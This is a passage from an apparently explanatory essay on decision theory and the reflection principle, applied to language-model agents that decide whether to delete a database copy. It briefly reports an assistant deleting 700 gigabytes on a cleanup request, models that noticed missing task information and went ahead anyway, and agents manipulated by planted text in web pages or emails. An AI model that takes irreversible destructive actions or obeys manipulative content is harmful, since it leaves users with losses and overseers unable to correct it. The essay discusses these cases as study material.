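# How an AI agent should defer to knowledge it expects to acquire later

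## An agent that knows its beliefs will change

An agent that makes decisions over time usually knows that it will be better informed later, which raises the question of how the knowledge it expects to acquire should affect what it believes and does now. The question belongs to both epistemology, the study of what it is reasonable to believe, and decision theory, the study of what it is reasonable to choose. Engineers also face it when they build language-model agents, which are language models that act in steps through tools such as a browser, a file system or a booking service. Proofs, thought experiments and formal models help establish what an agent should believe and do under stated assumptions, while simulations, controlled experiments on language models and records of deployed agents provide evidence of what artificial agents actually do.

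Suppose that an agent has to free disk space and can do so by deleting an old copy of a database. Its credence (degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true) that someone still needs the copy is 0.05. On some scale of value, deleting the copy is worth 10 if nobody needs it and −100 if somebody does, and keeping it is worth 0. The agent can delete the copy today or ask the database's owner, who will answer tomorrow. Real agents get jobs like this one. *AI-assistenten skulle städa datorn* (Habbe, 2026) describes an assistant that deleted 700 gigabytes after a developer asked it to clear out digital clutter.

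Decision theorists compare such options by their expected utility. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, or how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is the weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, and the weight of each outcome is its probability if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes this as a sum over outcomes o:

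EU(A) = Σ P(o, if A) × U(o)

Deleting the copy today has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. Keeping it is worth 0, so an agent that had to choose now, without learning anything more, should delete it.

That verdict depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who faces a 0.6 chance of rain. If carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. Changing the numbers to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the walker's order of preference, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to 4. The database case is just as sensitive to the sizes of the utilities. If losing a needed copy had a utility of −200, deleting would have an expected utility of −0.5. With the original utilities, deleting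 is better than keeping only if the credence that someone needs the copy is below 1/11, or about 0.09.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes the theory as the prevailing account of instrumental rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Imprecise probabilities are probably the most awkward of the four here, because an agent may have no good grounds for choosing a credence of 0.05 over one of 0.10, and at 0.10 the recommendation reverses.

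### What the owner's answer will do to the agent's credence

Suppose the owner answers correctly 90% of the time, whether or not anyone needs the copy. The agent can then divide its credence among four possibilities before it asks.

| | Owner will answer "needed" | Owner will answer "not needed" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone needs the copy | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Nobody needs the copy | 0.095 | 0.855 | 0.95 |
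| Total | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1 |

The standard rule for learning is conditionalization: move to the credence one already had conditional on what one has now learned. The motivating thought, according to *Conditionalization*, a chapter for a handbook of epistemology, is that learning should respect earlier suppositions. If the agent has worked out how likely it is that someone needs the copy supposing that the owner answers "not needed", it should adopt that very number when the answer comes. Writing Cr for the agent's credences before learning E and Cr′ for its credences afterwards, the rule is:

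Cr′(X) = Cr(X and E) / Cr(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the procedure into steps that are easy to follow on the table. If the owner answers "not needed", the agent sets its credence in the two possibilities with a "needed" answer to zero, then multiplies the other two credences by the same factor so that they sum to 1. Its credence that someone needs the copy becomes 0.005/0.86, or about 0.006. If the owner answers "needed", the same procedure gives 0.045/0.14, or about 0.32.

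The credence is only 0.32, even though the owner is right nine times in ten, because the agent began by thinking it very unlikely that anyone needed the copy. A mistaken "needed" (0.095) is therefore about twice as probable as a correct one (0.045). 0.32 is still far above 0.09, so an agent with that credence should keep the copy.

The average of the two later credences, each weighted by the probability of the answer that leads to it, is 0.86 × 0.0058 + 0.14 × 0.321 = 0.005 + 0.045 = 0.05, which is the agent's present credence. This equality between an agent's present credence and the average of its possible future credences is called the martingale property. The agent can still predict that its credence will probably fall, since "not needed" is much more likely than the other answer. But a rise would be larger than a fall, and the expected change is zero. This is because conditionalization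 divides each number in the table's top row by the total of its column, and averaging multiplies it by that total again. The result is the sum of the top row, which is the present credence.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) derives the general result from the law of total probability and shows that it holds however far ahead the agent looks. In one example, an analyst begins with equal credence in two hypotheses about a series of trials. Under the first, successes and failures are equally likely, while under the second, the chance of success could be anything from 0 to 1. Five successes in a row raise the analyst's credence in the second hypothesis from 0.5 to 16/19, or about 0.84. A sixth success has a probability of about 0.80 and would raise that credence to about 0.90. A failure has a probability of about 0.20 and would lower it to about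 0.60. Weighted by their probabilities, the possible rise and fall cancel exactly, so the analyst has no reason to raise the credence before seeing the sixth result.

*Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the LessWrong forum, describes the same balance, in which a probable small shift in one direction must offset an improbable large shift in the other. In the database case, the agent's credence has a 0.86 chance of falling by about 0.044 and a 0.14 chance of rising by about 0.27. Silence therefore counts as evidence. If a complaint from a colleague would raise the agent's credence that someone needs the copy, a week without complaints has to lower it, if only slightly.

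Learning is still worthwhile for an agent that expects to end up on average where it began, because it also expects to get closer to the truth. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* describes Alice, who has a credence of 0.1 that a die is loaded to land on five 20% of the time. Even if the die is loaded, a roll has an 80% chance of landing on another number, which would mislead her by lowering her credence to about 0.096. A five would raise it to about 0.118. Averaged over the rolls of a loaded die, her later credence is slightly above 0.1, which is closer to the truth.

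The owner's answer is much stronger evidence than one roll of a die. The agent's later credence will average about 0.29 if someone needs the copy and about 0.037 if nobody does. Either way, the agent can expect to move towards the truth, but it cannot be sure today which direction that is. Weighting the two averages by 0.05 and 0.95 gives 0.05 again.

### Belief now and action now

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes present beliefs as already a mixture of expected future beliefs. If a detective knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, she should be convinced today. If she knows only that it might, her present credence already includes that possibility. Similarly, an agent that expects the owner's answer tomorrow should not drop its credence to 0.006 today just because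 the answer will probably be "not needed". That would treat the likely answer as already given and ignore the other one, which the martingale property rules out.

But a matching average is a weak requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner with a credence of 0.5 in some claim who expects to learn whether it is true and then become certain of the wrong answer. The average of the later credences is still 0.5, but the reasoner should not defer to that future self. We need a stronger rule to determine when an agent should defer to its future self, such as the reflection principle. Under that principle, an agent's credence in a claim, conditional on its future credence in the claim being r, should be r.

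The agent's credence should stay at 0.05 until the owner answers, but the best action may change as soon as asking becomes possible, because the agent can now ask before choosing whether to delete or keep. Since 0.006 and 0.32 lie on opposite sides of 0.09, the agent's choice would depend on the answer, which gives the question its value. Working out how much value requires a further calculation, and the burden of asking counts against it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, describe this as a basic dilemma for language-model agents, which must either act on an incomplete request or interrupt the person who made it. Their method weighs the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it requires of the user.

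An agent can be 95% confident that a file is junk and still be right to leave it alone until tomorrow. It can also be right to act today even though it knows it will learn more by tomorrow, for instance when a mistake would do little harm and a delay would do a lot. Neither choice shows that its credence was wrong.

A language model may also express the right doubt and then act as if it had none. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with an uninterpretable placeholder and let models write out an analysis before they either acted or asked a clarifying question. Some responses acknowledged that the task information was missing and went ahead anyway. Testing whether a model notices its own ignorance is therefore a poor way to find out whether it will wait.

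### How later knowledge arrives

Observation is the simplest source of later knowledge, and the one the theory fits best. The agent might watch the disk overnight to see whether any program opens the database copy. It can list the possible results beforehand, estimate how probable each would be if someone needed the copy, and conditionalize on the actual result in the morning.

A person's answer is also something the agent observes, but how much it should change the agent's beliefs depends on what the person knows and how they understood the question. In the example, the 90% figure stands in for both. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) sets out a fuller model, in which the agent has credences about what the user intends. To evaluate a question, the agent draws an intention at random according to those credences, simulates the answer a user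 with that intention would give, revises its beliefs and estimates how well it would then act. The model also covers corrections that a user makes after the agent has acted, though a correction would come too late for a database copy that nobody can restore. The owner may also partly decide, rather than just report, whether anyone "needs" the copy.

Sometimes the agent learns by thinking longer about what it already has. Suppose it has the configuration files of every program on the system. These files determine whether any program reads the copy, but the agent has not yet traced the connections. If it traces them tonight, its credence will change without any new evidence. Conditionalization has difficulty accounting for such changes. In the best-known example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Einstein calculated in 1915 that general relativity entailed a long-known anomaly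 in Mercury's orbit. He rightly became more confident in the theory, using data that astronomers had had for at least fifty years. The difficulty arises because standard probability theory requires certainty in every logical truth. An ideal reasoner would have to be certain of even the 87,653rd digit of π, an example from Garrabrant and colleagues.

Their remedy is to treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices and to require, roughly, that no trader using an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited loss. Reasoners that meet this condition, which they call logical inductors, have an approximate version of the martingale property: the probability they give a claim today comes ever closer to the probability they expect to give it after more thought. The fuller *Logical Induction* (2016), by the same five researchers, adds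 that a logical inductor which knows what probabilities it will later assign starts to assign them in a timely manner. These results concern the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the bounds on how fast the approximation improves are poor, so the results guarantee nothing about one night's work on a set of configuration files.

Language models also change their stated opinions as they reason. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) treats the opinion at the start of a model's output as its prior credence and the opinion at the end as its later one, and uses a second model to assign a number to each. The paper leaves open whether language models have beliefs as people do. Here, "credence" means the confidence a model's text expresses, which may differ from whatever inside the model drives its actions.

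Finally, the agent itself may change between asking the owner and getting an answer. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, distinguish updates to a model's parameters from updates to the scaffold around it, meaning its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse. If an engineer adds a note to the agent's memory that the finance team uses the copy, the effect is much like that of an observation. Retraining is harder to fit into the table above, because it can change how the agent responds to an answer, and perhaps which outcomes it counts as bad.

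A later version of the agent may also reason better than the present one, in ways the present one cannot work out in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this problem Vingean reflection. Classical Bayesian decision theory is little help because it assumes that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Under that assumption, an agent that knew its successor would act rationally could calculate what the successor would do, and would not need to trust it.

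## The reflection principle and its exceptions

Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in a 1984 article, *Belief and the Will*, and defended a more general version in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). If Cr0 stands for an agent's credences now and Cr1 for its credences at some later time, the principle for any claim A is:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r

The upright bar means "supposing that". *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. Philosophers usually call the principle Reflection.

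An agent that is sure it will conditionalize on the database owner's answer automatically satisfies Reflection. Tomorrow, its credence that someone needs the copy will be 0.32 if and only if the owner answers "needed". Supposing that its later credence will be 0.32 is therefore the same as supposing that the owner will answer "needed", and the agent's present credence given that answer is also 0.32.

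The martingale property follows from Reflection in two steps. By the law of total probability, the agent's present credence in A is an average of its credences under each supposition about its later credence:

Cr0(A) = Σ Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) × Cr0(Cr1(A) = r)

Reflection allows us to replace the first factor with r:

Cr0(A) = Σ r × Cr0(Cr1(A) = r)

Reflection implies the martingale property, which is that an agent's present credence equals its expected future credence, but the converse is false. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that expects to become certain of the wrong answer. It has the martingale property but violates Reflection, because conditional on its becoming certain of the claim, its present credence in the claim is 0, where Reflection requires 1.

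### The betting argument

Van Fraassen's original case for Reflection was a Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers individually fair but that together are certain to lose it money. A diachronic Dutch book contains bets made at different times. The argument treats a credence as a price, so an agent with a credence of 0.5 in A will buy or sell, for 0.50, a ticket that pays 1 if A is true.

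Suppose an agent violates Reflection. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to having a credence of 0.8 in A tomorrow, but its present credence in A, conditional on having that credence tomorrow, is only 0.5. A bookmaker following Briggs's recipe offers the agent three bets.

- **Bet 1, today.** The agent sells a ticket on A for 0.50. The sale is off unless its credence tomorrow is 0.8.
- **Bet 2, today.** The agent wins 0.15 if its credence tomorrow is 0.8 and loses 0.15 if it is anything else.
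- **Bet 3, tomorrow, and only if its credence is then 0.8.** The agent buys a ticket on A for 0.80.

| Agent's gain or loss | Later credence 0.8, A true | Later credence 0.8, A false | Any other later credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −0.50 | +0.50 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Bet 3 | +0.20 | −0.80 | no bet |
| Total | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

If its credence becomes 0.8, the agent buys back for 0.80 what it sold for 0.50 and loses 0.30. Bet 2 spreads that loss evenly over all the possibilities, so the agent loses 0.15 whatever happens. In general, the loss is d(r − n), where d is the probability that the agent's later credence in A will be r, and n is its present credence in A supposing that it will be. When r is smaller than n, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet.

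Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher have objected that an agent might foresee the sure loss and decline the first bet. Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms has answered them. In any case, the bets are supposed to expose a fault in the agent's credences, and that fault, if it is one, would exist even if no one offered the bets.

The argument matters beyond Reflection because the standard betting argument for conditionalization is almost identical. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) credits David Lewis with the proof that, in certain natural learning scenarios, a bookmaker can exploit an agent that follows any updating rule other than conditionalization. Lewis's bets are the three above with "its credence tomorrow is 0.8" replaced by "it learns E". So if Reflection is false, the betting argument for it is flawed, and we need a reason to keep trusting the one for conditionalization.

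### Six kinds of counterexample

Briggs sorts the counterexamples to Reflection into six types, all of which concern people. The parallels with AI agents below are this report's inferences, and neither Briggs nor the other philosophers draw them.

David Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take LSQ before tomorrow, Reflection requires you to adopt that credence now, which would clearly be a mistake. Retraining could put an AI agent in a similar position. If an agent learns that its developer is about to fine-tune it on faulty data, which will make it confident that nobody ever needs old database copies, it has no reason to be more confident of that today.

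William Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti for dinner, and you know that a year from now you will have forgotten this dinner. You will remember only that you have spaghetti 10% of the time, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.10. But your credence now should be close to 1, because you are eating it.

Of the six, this is probably the closest to a language-model agent's ordinary work, because such an agent can work with only a limited amount of text at once and may lose older material during a long job. Suppose the agent has just read a message in which the finance team mentions using the database copy, and its credence that someone needs the copy has risen to 0.99. If the message drops out of its context overnight, its credence will be back at 0.05 tomorrow. The agent should still hold its credence at 0.99 today, keep the copy, and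 save the message where it will find it later.

Frank Arntzenius describes a stranger case, in which nobody forgets anything. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. You are on the mountain path and can see that you are. When you arrive, your memories will be genuine, but you would have had the same ones if you had gone by sea, so your credence that you came by the mountains will be 1/2. An AI agent whose memory file other people can edit has a similar problem. Even if nobody edits the file, the agent reading it tomorrow may be unable to rule out that somebody did, which makes an accurate record weaker evidence.

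Patrick Maher's counterexample is about persuasion. Your friend Persi, a magician, is going to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90% certain that he knows, but he is so eloquent that you will become completely certain that he does. Even supposing that you will be certain of heads tomorrow, you should not be certain of heads now, because you know today that Persi might be guessing. Similarly, an agent that reads web pages and emails can expect some of them to contain text written to manipulate it, and may know that such text sometimes succeeds.

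The weakest of the six counterexamples is Luc Bovens's small-town scientist, who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. If she thinks there is a 0.7 probability that her credence will be 0.01 by then, Reflection caps her present credence at 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.31. The objection is that expecting evidence against a hypothesis is different from having it, but she already has the record of other scientists' discoveries, which is evidence of how much her own results are worth. A coding agent that thinks it has found the cause of a bug should be similarly cautious if it knows that most such diagnoses fail when tested.

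Briggs adds a case about changing standards of evidence. An agnostic is considering a PhD at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, who think, roughly, that belief can be a matter of choice. The agnostic expects to come out a theist. Reflection requires the agnostic to have a credence of 0.90 in God's existence on the supposition that their later credence will be 0.90, although enrolling at a university is no evidence that God exists. Retraining may also change how an AI agent weighs evidence, for instance by giving more weight to users' assurances. Whether the agent should defer to its retrained self depends on whether the new weighting is better, and the agent may be unable to tell.

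### Van Fraassen's defence

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer wanted to base his arguments on bets, which he thought brought in an oversimplified theory of decision. His new argument starts with a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news and updates the forecast overnight. If the forecaster's own procedures would put the chance of rain below 20% by morning whatever data came in overnight, the evening forecast is defective whether or not it rains, because it cannot be the best available estimate of the morning one. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion about an event must lie within the range of opinions they think they may have later. He calls this the General Reflection Principle. It also covers people with vague opinions, such as someone who thinks only that rain is two to three times as likely as not.

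For an agent with exact credences, the general principle leads back to the original one. Consider a quantity that is worth 1 − x if the agent's later credence in A is x and A is true, −x if its later credence is x and A is false, and 0 if its later credence is anything else. Whatever credence the agent ends up with, it will then expect this quantity to be worth 0. Its present expectation has to lie in the range of its possible later ones, so that must be 0 too:

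Cr0(A and Cr1(A) = x) − x × Cr0(Cr1(A) = x) = 0

Dividing by Cr0(Cr1(A) = x) gives Reflection. The derivation assumes that the agent will know its own credence at the later time. Van Fraassen states this assumption explicitly, and much of the recent dispute is about it.

Van Fraassen answers the counterexamples with a dilemma. Imagine a scientist who rejects materialism but discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe it, and that her own diet will be deficient for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks she should say that, now she has been warned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons. She may feel drawn to materialism, but she can discount the feeling, just as people who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains adjust their predictions when the chilblains get worse. If the deficiency is so strong that she can no longer discount the feeling,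 what she says in five years will not express her opinion. Reflection does not apply in that case, just as it does not apply to the time after her death.

I do not think this settles the matter for an agent that has to plan. A person on LSQ may jump off a roof whether or not we call their confidence an opinion, so their earlier self has good reason to lock the door. An AI agent will likewise act tomorrow on whatever credence it has then. It may also have no control over the result of retraining, whereas the scientist can promise to watch her own reasoning.

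Van Fraassen treats forgetting separately, as a matter of managing one's memory well. He suggests that a year from now you should have a definite opinion about how often you ate a certain food, but a completely vague one about whether you ate it on any particular day. A completely vague opinion ranges from 0 to 1, so it includes your present credence and satisfies the general principle. This is sensible advice about keeping records, since an agent that has lost a message should not mistake a base rate for knowledge of the case. But so vague an opinion does not help an agent decide tomorrow whether to delete or keep the copy. Spohn (2023) instead pairs van Fraassen's principle with a backward-looking one for forgetting and other unfavourable changes.

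### Giving up the principle, or part of it

Christensen replies more simply that conflicting beliefs are a problem only when an agent holds them at the same time. An agent whose beliefs today conflict with its beliefs tomorrow has merely changed its mind, and is no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. Diachronic Dutch books therefore do not show that an agent is irrational. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden generalises this argument, claiming that the relation between one person at two times is not importantly different, for judging rationality, from the relation between two people. This view conflicts with conditionalization as well as Reflection.

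Briggs thinks that goes too far, because people need some coherence over time to reason and plan. The database agent's plan to ask the owner and act on the answer makes sense only if the agent can count on its later self to respond to the answer in the way it now thinks right. On Christensen's view, nothing would be wrong with an agent that planned to do this and then, for no reason, updated in the opposite direction.

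Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock keep Reflection as a norm with exceptions. They describe "Rational Joe", who sometimes misjudges his evidence but corrects his errors when he notices them. Joe expects to overestimate the force of his evidence as much as he underestimates it, so the expected errors cancel and he obeys Reflection. Briggs objects that most of us know of faults in ourselves that we cannot correct, and that we would be unwise to copy Joe. Merely suspecting that we have such faults is enough to make us violate Reflection, and it is hard to see why admitting this suspicion would be a mistake. Green and Hitchcock also do not explain clearly what happens to the betting argument in the exceptional cases.

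### Qualified and Distorted Reflection

Other philosophers had suggested that you should defer to your future self only if you trust its evidence and its judgment. Briggs turns the suggestion into a theorem. Let B be any of the things the agent might learn between now and later. Qualified Reflection is:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r, provided that the agent is certain, for every B, that

(i) Cr1(A | B) will equal Cr0(A | B), and

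(ii) B is true if Cr1(B) = 1

Clause (i) means that the agent is certain it will respond to whatever it learns as it now thinks it should. Clause (ii) means that the agent is certain that whatever it thinks it has learned will be true. Briggs also assumes that the agent knows its own present credences, that exactly one of the Bs will be everything the agent learns, and that the agent is certain conditionalization is the right way to update.

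The proof is short. If the agent's later credence in A will be r, then it will learn one of the Bs that lead to r. By clause (ii), that B is true. By clause (i), the agent's present credence in A given any such B is already r. The average of these conditional credences is therefore r, however many such Bs there are.

*Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a shift from a prior to a set of possible posteriors can be represented as conditionalization if and only if the prior and posteriors satisfy a general form of Reflection. This may be useful when nobody can say exactly what an agent learned. If an agent's present credences and its possible credences after retraining satisfied this condition, we could model the retraining as learning even without a list of the evidence. Otherwise, no list of evidence would allow us to model it that way.

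Few agents can be certain of clauses (i) and (ii), so Briggs also gives a rule for agents that expect to go wrong. Distorted Reflection is:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D_r

Here D_r is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence its evidence would support:

D_r = Σ [r − Cr0(A | W)] × Cr0(W) / Cr0(Cr1(A) = r)

Each W combines one of the things the agent might learn with its having a later credence of r.

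In the example of Persi's coin, if Persi reports heads, there is a 0.90 chance that he knows, a 0.05 chance that he guessed correctly and a 0.05 chance that he guessed wrongly. Your evidence will therefore support a credence of 0.95 in heads, but your credence will be 1. The chance of this happening is 0.5, so D_1 = (1 − 0.95) × 0.5/0.5 = 0.05. Supposing that you will be certain of heads, your credence in heads now should be 1 − 0.05, or 0.95.

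Briggs gets the same answer if Persi talks faster when he is guessing. A slow report of heads has a probability of 0.45 and justifies certainty. A fast one has a probability of 0.05 and justifies a credence of only 0.5, though you will be certain anyway. D_1 is then 0.5 × 0.05/0.5, or 0.05.

We can do the same for the database. Suppose the agent knows that it will be certain of whatever the owner says, although the owner is right only 90% of the time. If the owner answers "needed", the agent's credence will rise to 1, while the evidence supports about 0.32. D_1 is therefore about 0.68, and the formula gives 0.32. If the owner answers "not needed", the agent's credence will fall to 0, and the formula corrects this to 0.006.

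The agent's expected future credence is now 0.14, the probability of a "needed" answer. If the agent had to choose without asking and adopted 0.14 as its present credence, that credence would exceed the threshold of 0.09. The agent would then keep the copy when it should delete it, and its only reason would be that it expects to be gullible.

In the LSQ case, suppose that no evidence you might get could justify a credence of 0.99 that you can fly, and that your having that credence has no bearing on whether you can. Then D_r is 0.99 minus your present credence, and the formula returns your present credence, so learning that you will be confident that you can fly should not change it. The spaghetti case works the same way.

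Distorted Reflection follows from the probability calculus, so it adds no information beyond what the agent supplies. To calculate D_r, the agent needs to know how likely it is to go wrong and by how much. Briggs compares the formula to Bayes's theorem, which is also useful because it breaks a difficult probability into easier ones. D_r can also be zero when the agent expects large errors that cancel out, as in Rational Joe's case. Joe obeys Reflection because he does not know which way he will err, which is a poor reason for trusting his future judgment.

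Briggs accepts that the small-town scientist should obey Reflection if she expects to get evidence that is true and not misleading. A prospective student at William James University should defer to their future self if the university will teach them to notice evidence they had been missing. If it will ruin their judgment, the case is like LSQ, and they should not defer. If it will do some of each, the case is like Persi, and they should defer in part.

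### Incoherence and self-doubt

Briggs argues that the betting argument seemed to prove more than Qualified Reflection because a Dutch book can reveal either incoherence or self-doubt. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, because no possible world makes both beliefs true. Someone who only believes that they have contradictory beliefs is self-doubting, and may be right, since people do have contradictory beliefs.

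To tell the two apart, Briggs holds fixed the bets the agent actually accepts and asks whether they would lose money in every possible world, including worlds where the agent would have bet differently. Suppose the agent in the table ends up with a credence other than 0.8. It has made Bets 1 and 2 and lost 0.15. In a world where its later credence was 0.8 and A was false, the same two bets would have paid 0.50 and 0.15, for a gain of 0.65. Since the bets do not lose in every world, the agent is only self-doubting.

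Following Lewis, Briggs assumes that the agent cannot mistake its evidence, and so considers only worlds in which what the agent learned is true. An agent that fails to conditionalize, by contrast, loses in all of those worlds. On this account, violating conditionalization is incoherent, but violating Reflection amounts to suspecting that one will violate conditionalization, and that suspicion may be entirely reasonable.

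*Diachronic Dutch Books* argues that the test fails. Suppose someone suspects that they will forget their spaghetti dinner, and also that they will know tomorrow what their credence is, perhaps because they will see how they respond to a bet. Their later credence is then part of their evidence, so the test considers only worlds in which they have that credence. The bets lose in all of those worlds, so the test classes the person as incoherent. But the only change is that the person has more self-knowledge, and it is hard to see how that could make a coherent person incoherent.

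Briggs was willing to accept this result, on the grounds that a coherent agent must be certain that it will conditionalize. *Diachronic Dutch Books* replies with the example of a chess spectator who works quickly through the possible moves and correctly concludes which player can force checkmate. She is confident of her reasoning but not quite certain. Calling her incoherent would be too strict. I find this persuasive, and it casts some doubt on the betting argument for conditionalization. There may be a good reason to accept that argument and reject the one for Reflection, but Briggs's test does not provide one.

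### Agents unsure of their own credences

Much of the recent dispute is about whether an agent can coherently violate Reflection because it does not know its own credences. *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* (Zollman and Dorst, 2024) gives a simple example. A woman has a credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads. If it lands heads, she will become certain that it did. If it lands tails, her credence in heads will stay at 0.5. Her expected future credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so she violates Reflection.

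If the coin lands tails, she could correct this by noticing that she is unsure and inferring that it did not land heads, but only if she knows that she is unsure. Zollman and Dorst call an agent who lacks this knowledge non-introspective. They distinguish her from an unstable agent, who always knows her own credences. When the coin lands tails, the unstable agent remains unsure because she now thinks it may have landed heads without her noticing, although the day before she was certain that this could not happen.

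A bookmaker who can respond to both agents' prices can exploit them. Today he buys a ticket on heads from the agent for 0.50. If her price for heads is still 0.50 tomorrow, he sells her two tickets at that price. She loses 0.50 if the coin lands heads, because she has to pay out 1 on the ticket she sold for 0.50. She also loses 0.50 if it lands tails, because she received 0.50 for the ticket she sold but paid 1 for two worthless tickets.

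When the non-introspective agent is about to set a price of 0.50, she can infer from this that the coin landed tails and change the price. Her credence in heads then drops to 0, so she no longer violates Reflection. As long as she knows that she reliably acts on her credences, she can work out what they are from what she is about to do, and the violation disappears as soon as it would affect her choice.

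Even a bookmaker who has to fix all his bets in advance can exploit the unstable agent. Today he offers her a bet that pays 2 if the coin lands tails, loses 1 if it lands heads and she notices, and loses 100 if it lands heads and she does not. She accepts because she is certain that she will notice if the coin lands heads. Tomorrow he offers a bet that loses 3 on tails, pays 7 on unnoticed heads and pays nothing on noticed heads. If by then she gives tails and unnoticed heads a credence of 0.5 each, she accepts again. Her total loss is 1 if the coin lands tails or she notices heads, and 93 otherwise. No fixed set of bets can exploit the non-introspective agent in this way.

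Zollman and Dorst leave open which bookmaker provides the right test, but they argue that it depends on how reliably credences lead to action. If a person's credence is 0.6 and random noise shifts the figure each time she uses it, then seeing herself accept a bet does not tell her exactly what she believes. She can therefore remain ignorant of her own credences and continue to violate Reflection. The noise also makes it harder to say what would make her incoherent. Even someone with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails will sometimes refuse a losing bet because of the noise, so no set of bets guarantees a loss.

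The noisy case may well be the relevant one for language models, although Zollman and Dorst do not discuss them. A model can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice, and its behavior may match neither answer. It could not then reliably learn its credence by reading its own output.

Obeying Reflection can also leave an agent worse off. The non-introspective agent could satisfy it by ignoring the coin and keeping a credence of 0.5 in heads however it lands, but she would then give up the chance of finding out that it landed heads. If she doesn't ignore the coin, her future self will either know that it landed heads or still have a credence of 0.5. She would therefore do at least as well by leaving any decision about the coin to that future self as by making it now, which is the idea behind total trust.

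## Deferring to a future self that may be mistaken

An agent can have good reason to defer to its future self even if that self will doubt its own judgment. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of deference that allows for such doubt. In the paper, an "expert" can be anything whose opinions you have reason to follow, such as a better-informed person, your present evidence or your future self. The paper calls an expert "modest" if it is not certain that its own opinions are the ones to follow.

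### Why Reflection fails for modest experts

In their simplest example, you do not know which of two possible worlds, a or b, is actual. The expert is whatever credence your evidence makes rational. The evidence is ambiguous, so even a perfectly rational person could be unsure what it supports. It supports a credence in a of 0.7 in world a and 0.4 in world b.

If you suppose that the expert's credence in a is 0.7, your credence in a should be 1, because the expert has that credence only in world a. But Reflection requires your credence to be 0.7. If you suppose that the expert's credence is 0.4, yours should be 0, but Reflection requires 0.4. The same conflict arises for every modest expert. When you suppose that a particular set of opinions is the expert's, you have to be certain that it is, but a modest expert with those opinions is not certain that they are the expert's. You therefore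 cannot satisfy Reflection and also think that the expert might be modest.

If P stands for the expert's credences, whatever they turn out to be, and ρ for one particular set of credences, Reflection towards an expert is:

Cr0(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A)

This formula conditions on all of the expert's credences, while van Fraassen's conditions only on the credence in A. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, proves that the two versions differ only for experts with an odd circular pattern of opinions. For example, if three worlds are arranged in a ring, the expert might divide its credence equally between the actual world and the next one in the ring. The exception disappears if we add an irrelevant coin toss to the description of each world, and Gallow concludes that philosophers can safely ignore the exception.

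The most popular repair is New Reflection:

Cr0(A | P = ρ) = ρ(A | P = ρ)

You adopt the opinion that the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert, which removes the conflict. If an expert with a credence of 0.7 in world a learned that this was the right credence, it would become certain that a was actual, as you do.

But New Reflection also lets you "defer" to a source that you know to be wrong. Suppose the expert's credence in a is 0.2 in world a and 0.8 in world b, while yours is 0.5. Given that the expert's credence is 0.2, you are certain of a, and the expert would be too if it learned its own credence. The same holds for 0.8 and b, so New Reflection is satisfied. Yet the expert favours the wrong world in both cases, so it would be sure to lose an even-odds bet on which world is actual. The martingale property is satisfied too, since your expectation of the expert's credence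 is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which equals your own credence.

### Letting the expert decide

Dorst and colleagues propose that to defer to someone's opinions is to prefer that they make your decisions, using your utilities and their credences. Let S be the strategy of taking whichever option has the highest expected utility by the expert's credences, and let E0 be an expectation calculated with your own. Their condition, which they call Value, is that in every decision problem and for every option O:

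E0(S) ≥ E0(O)

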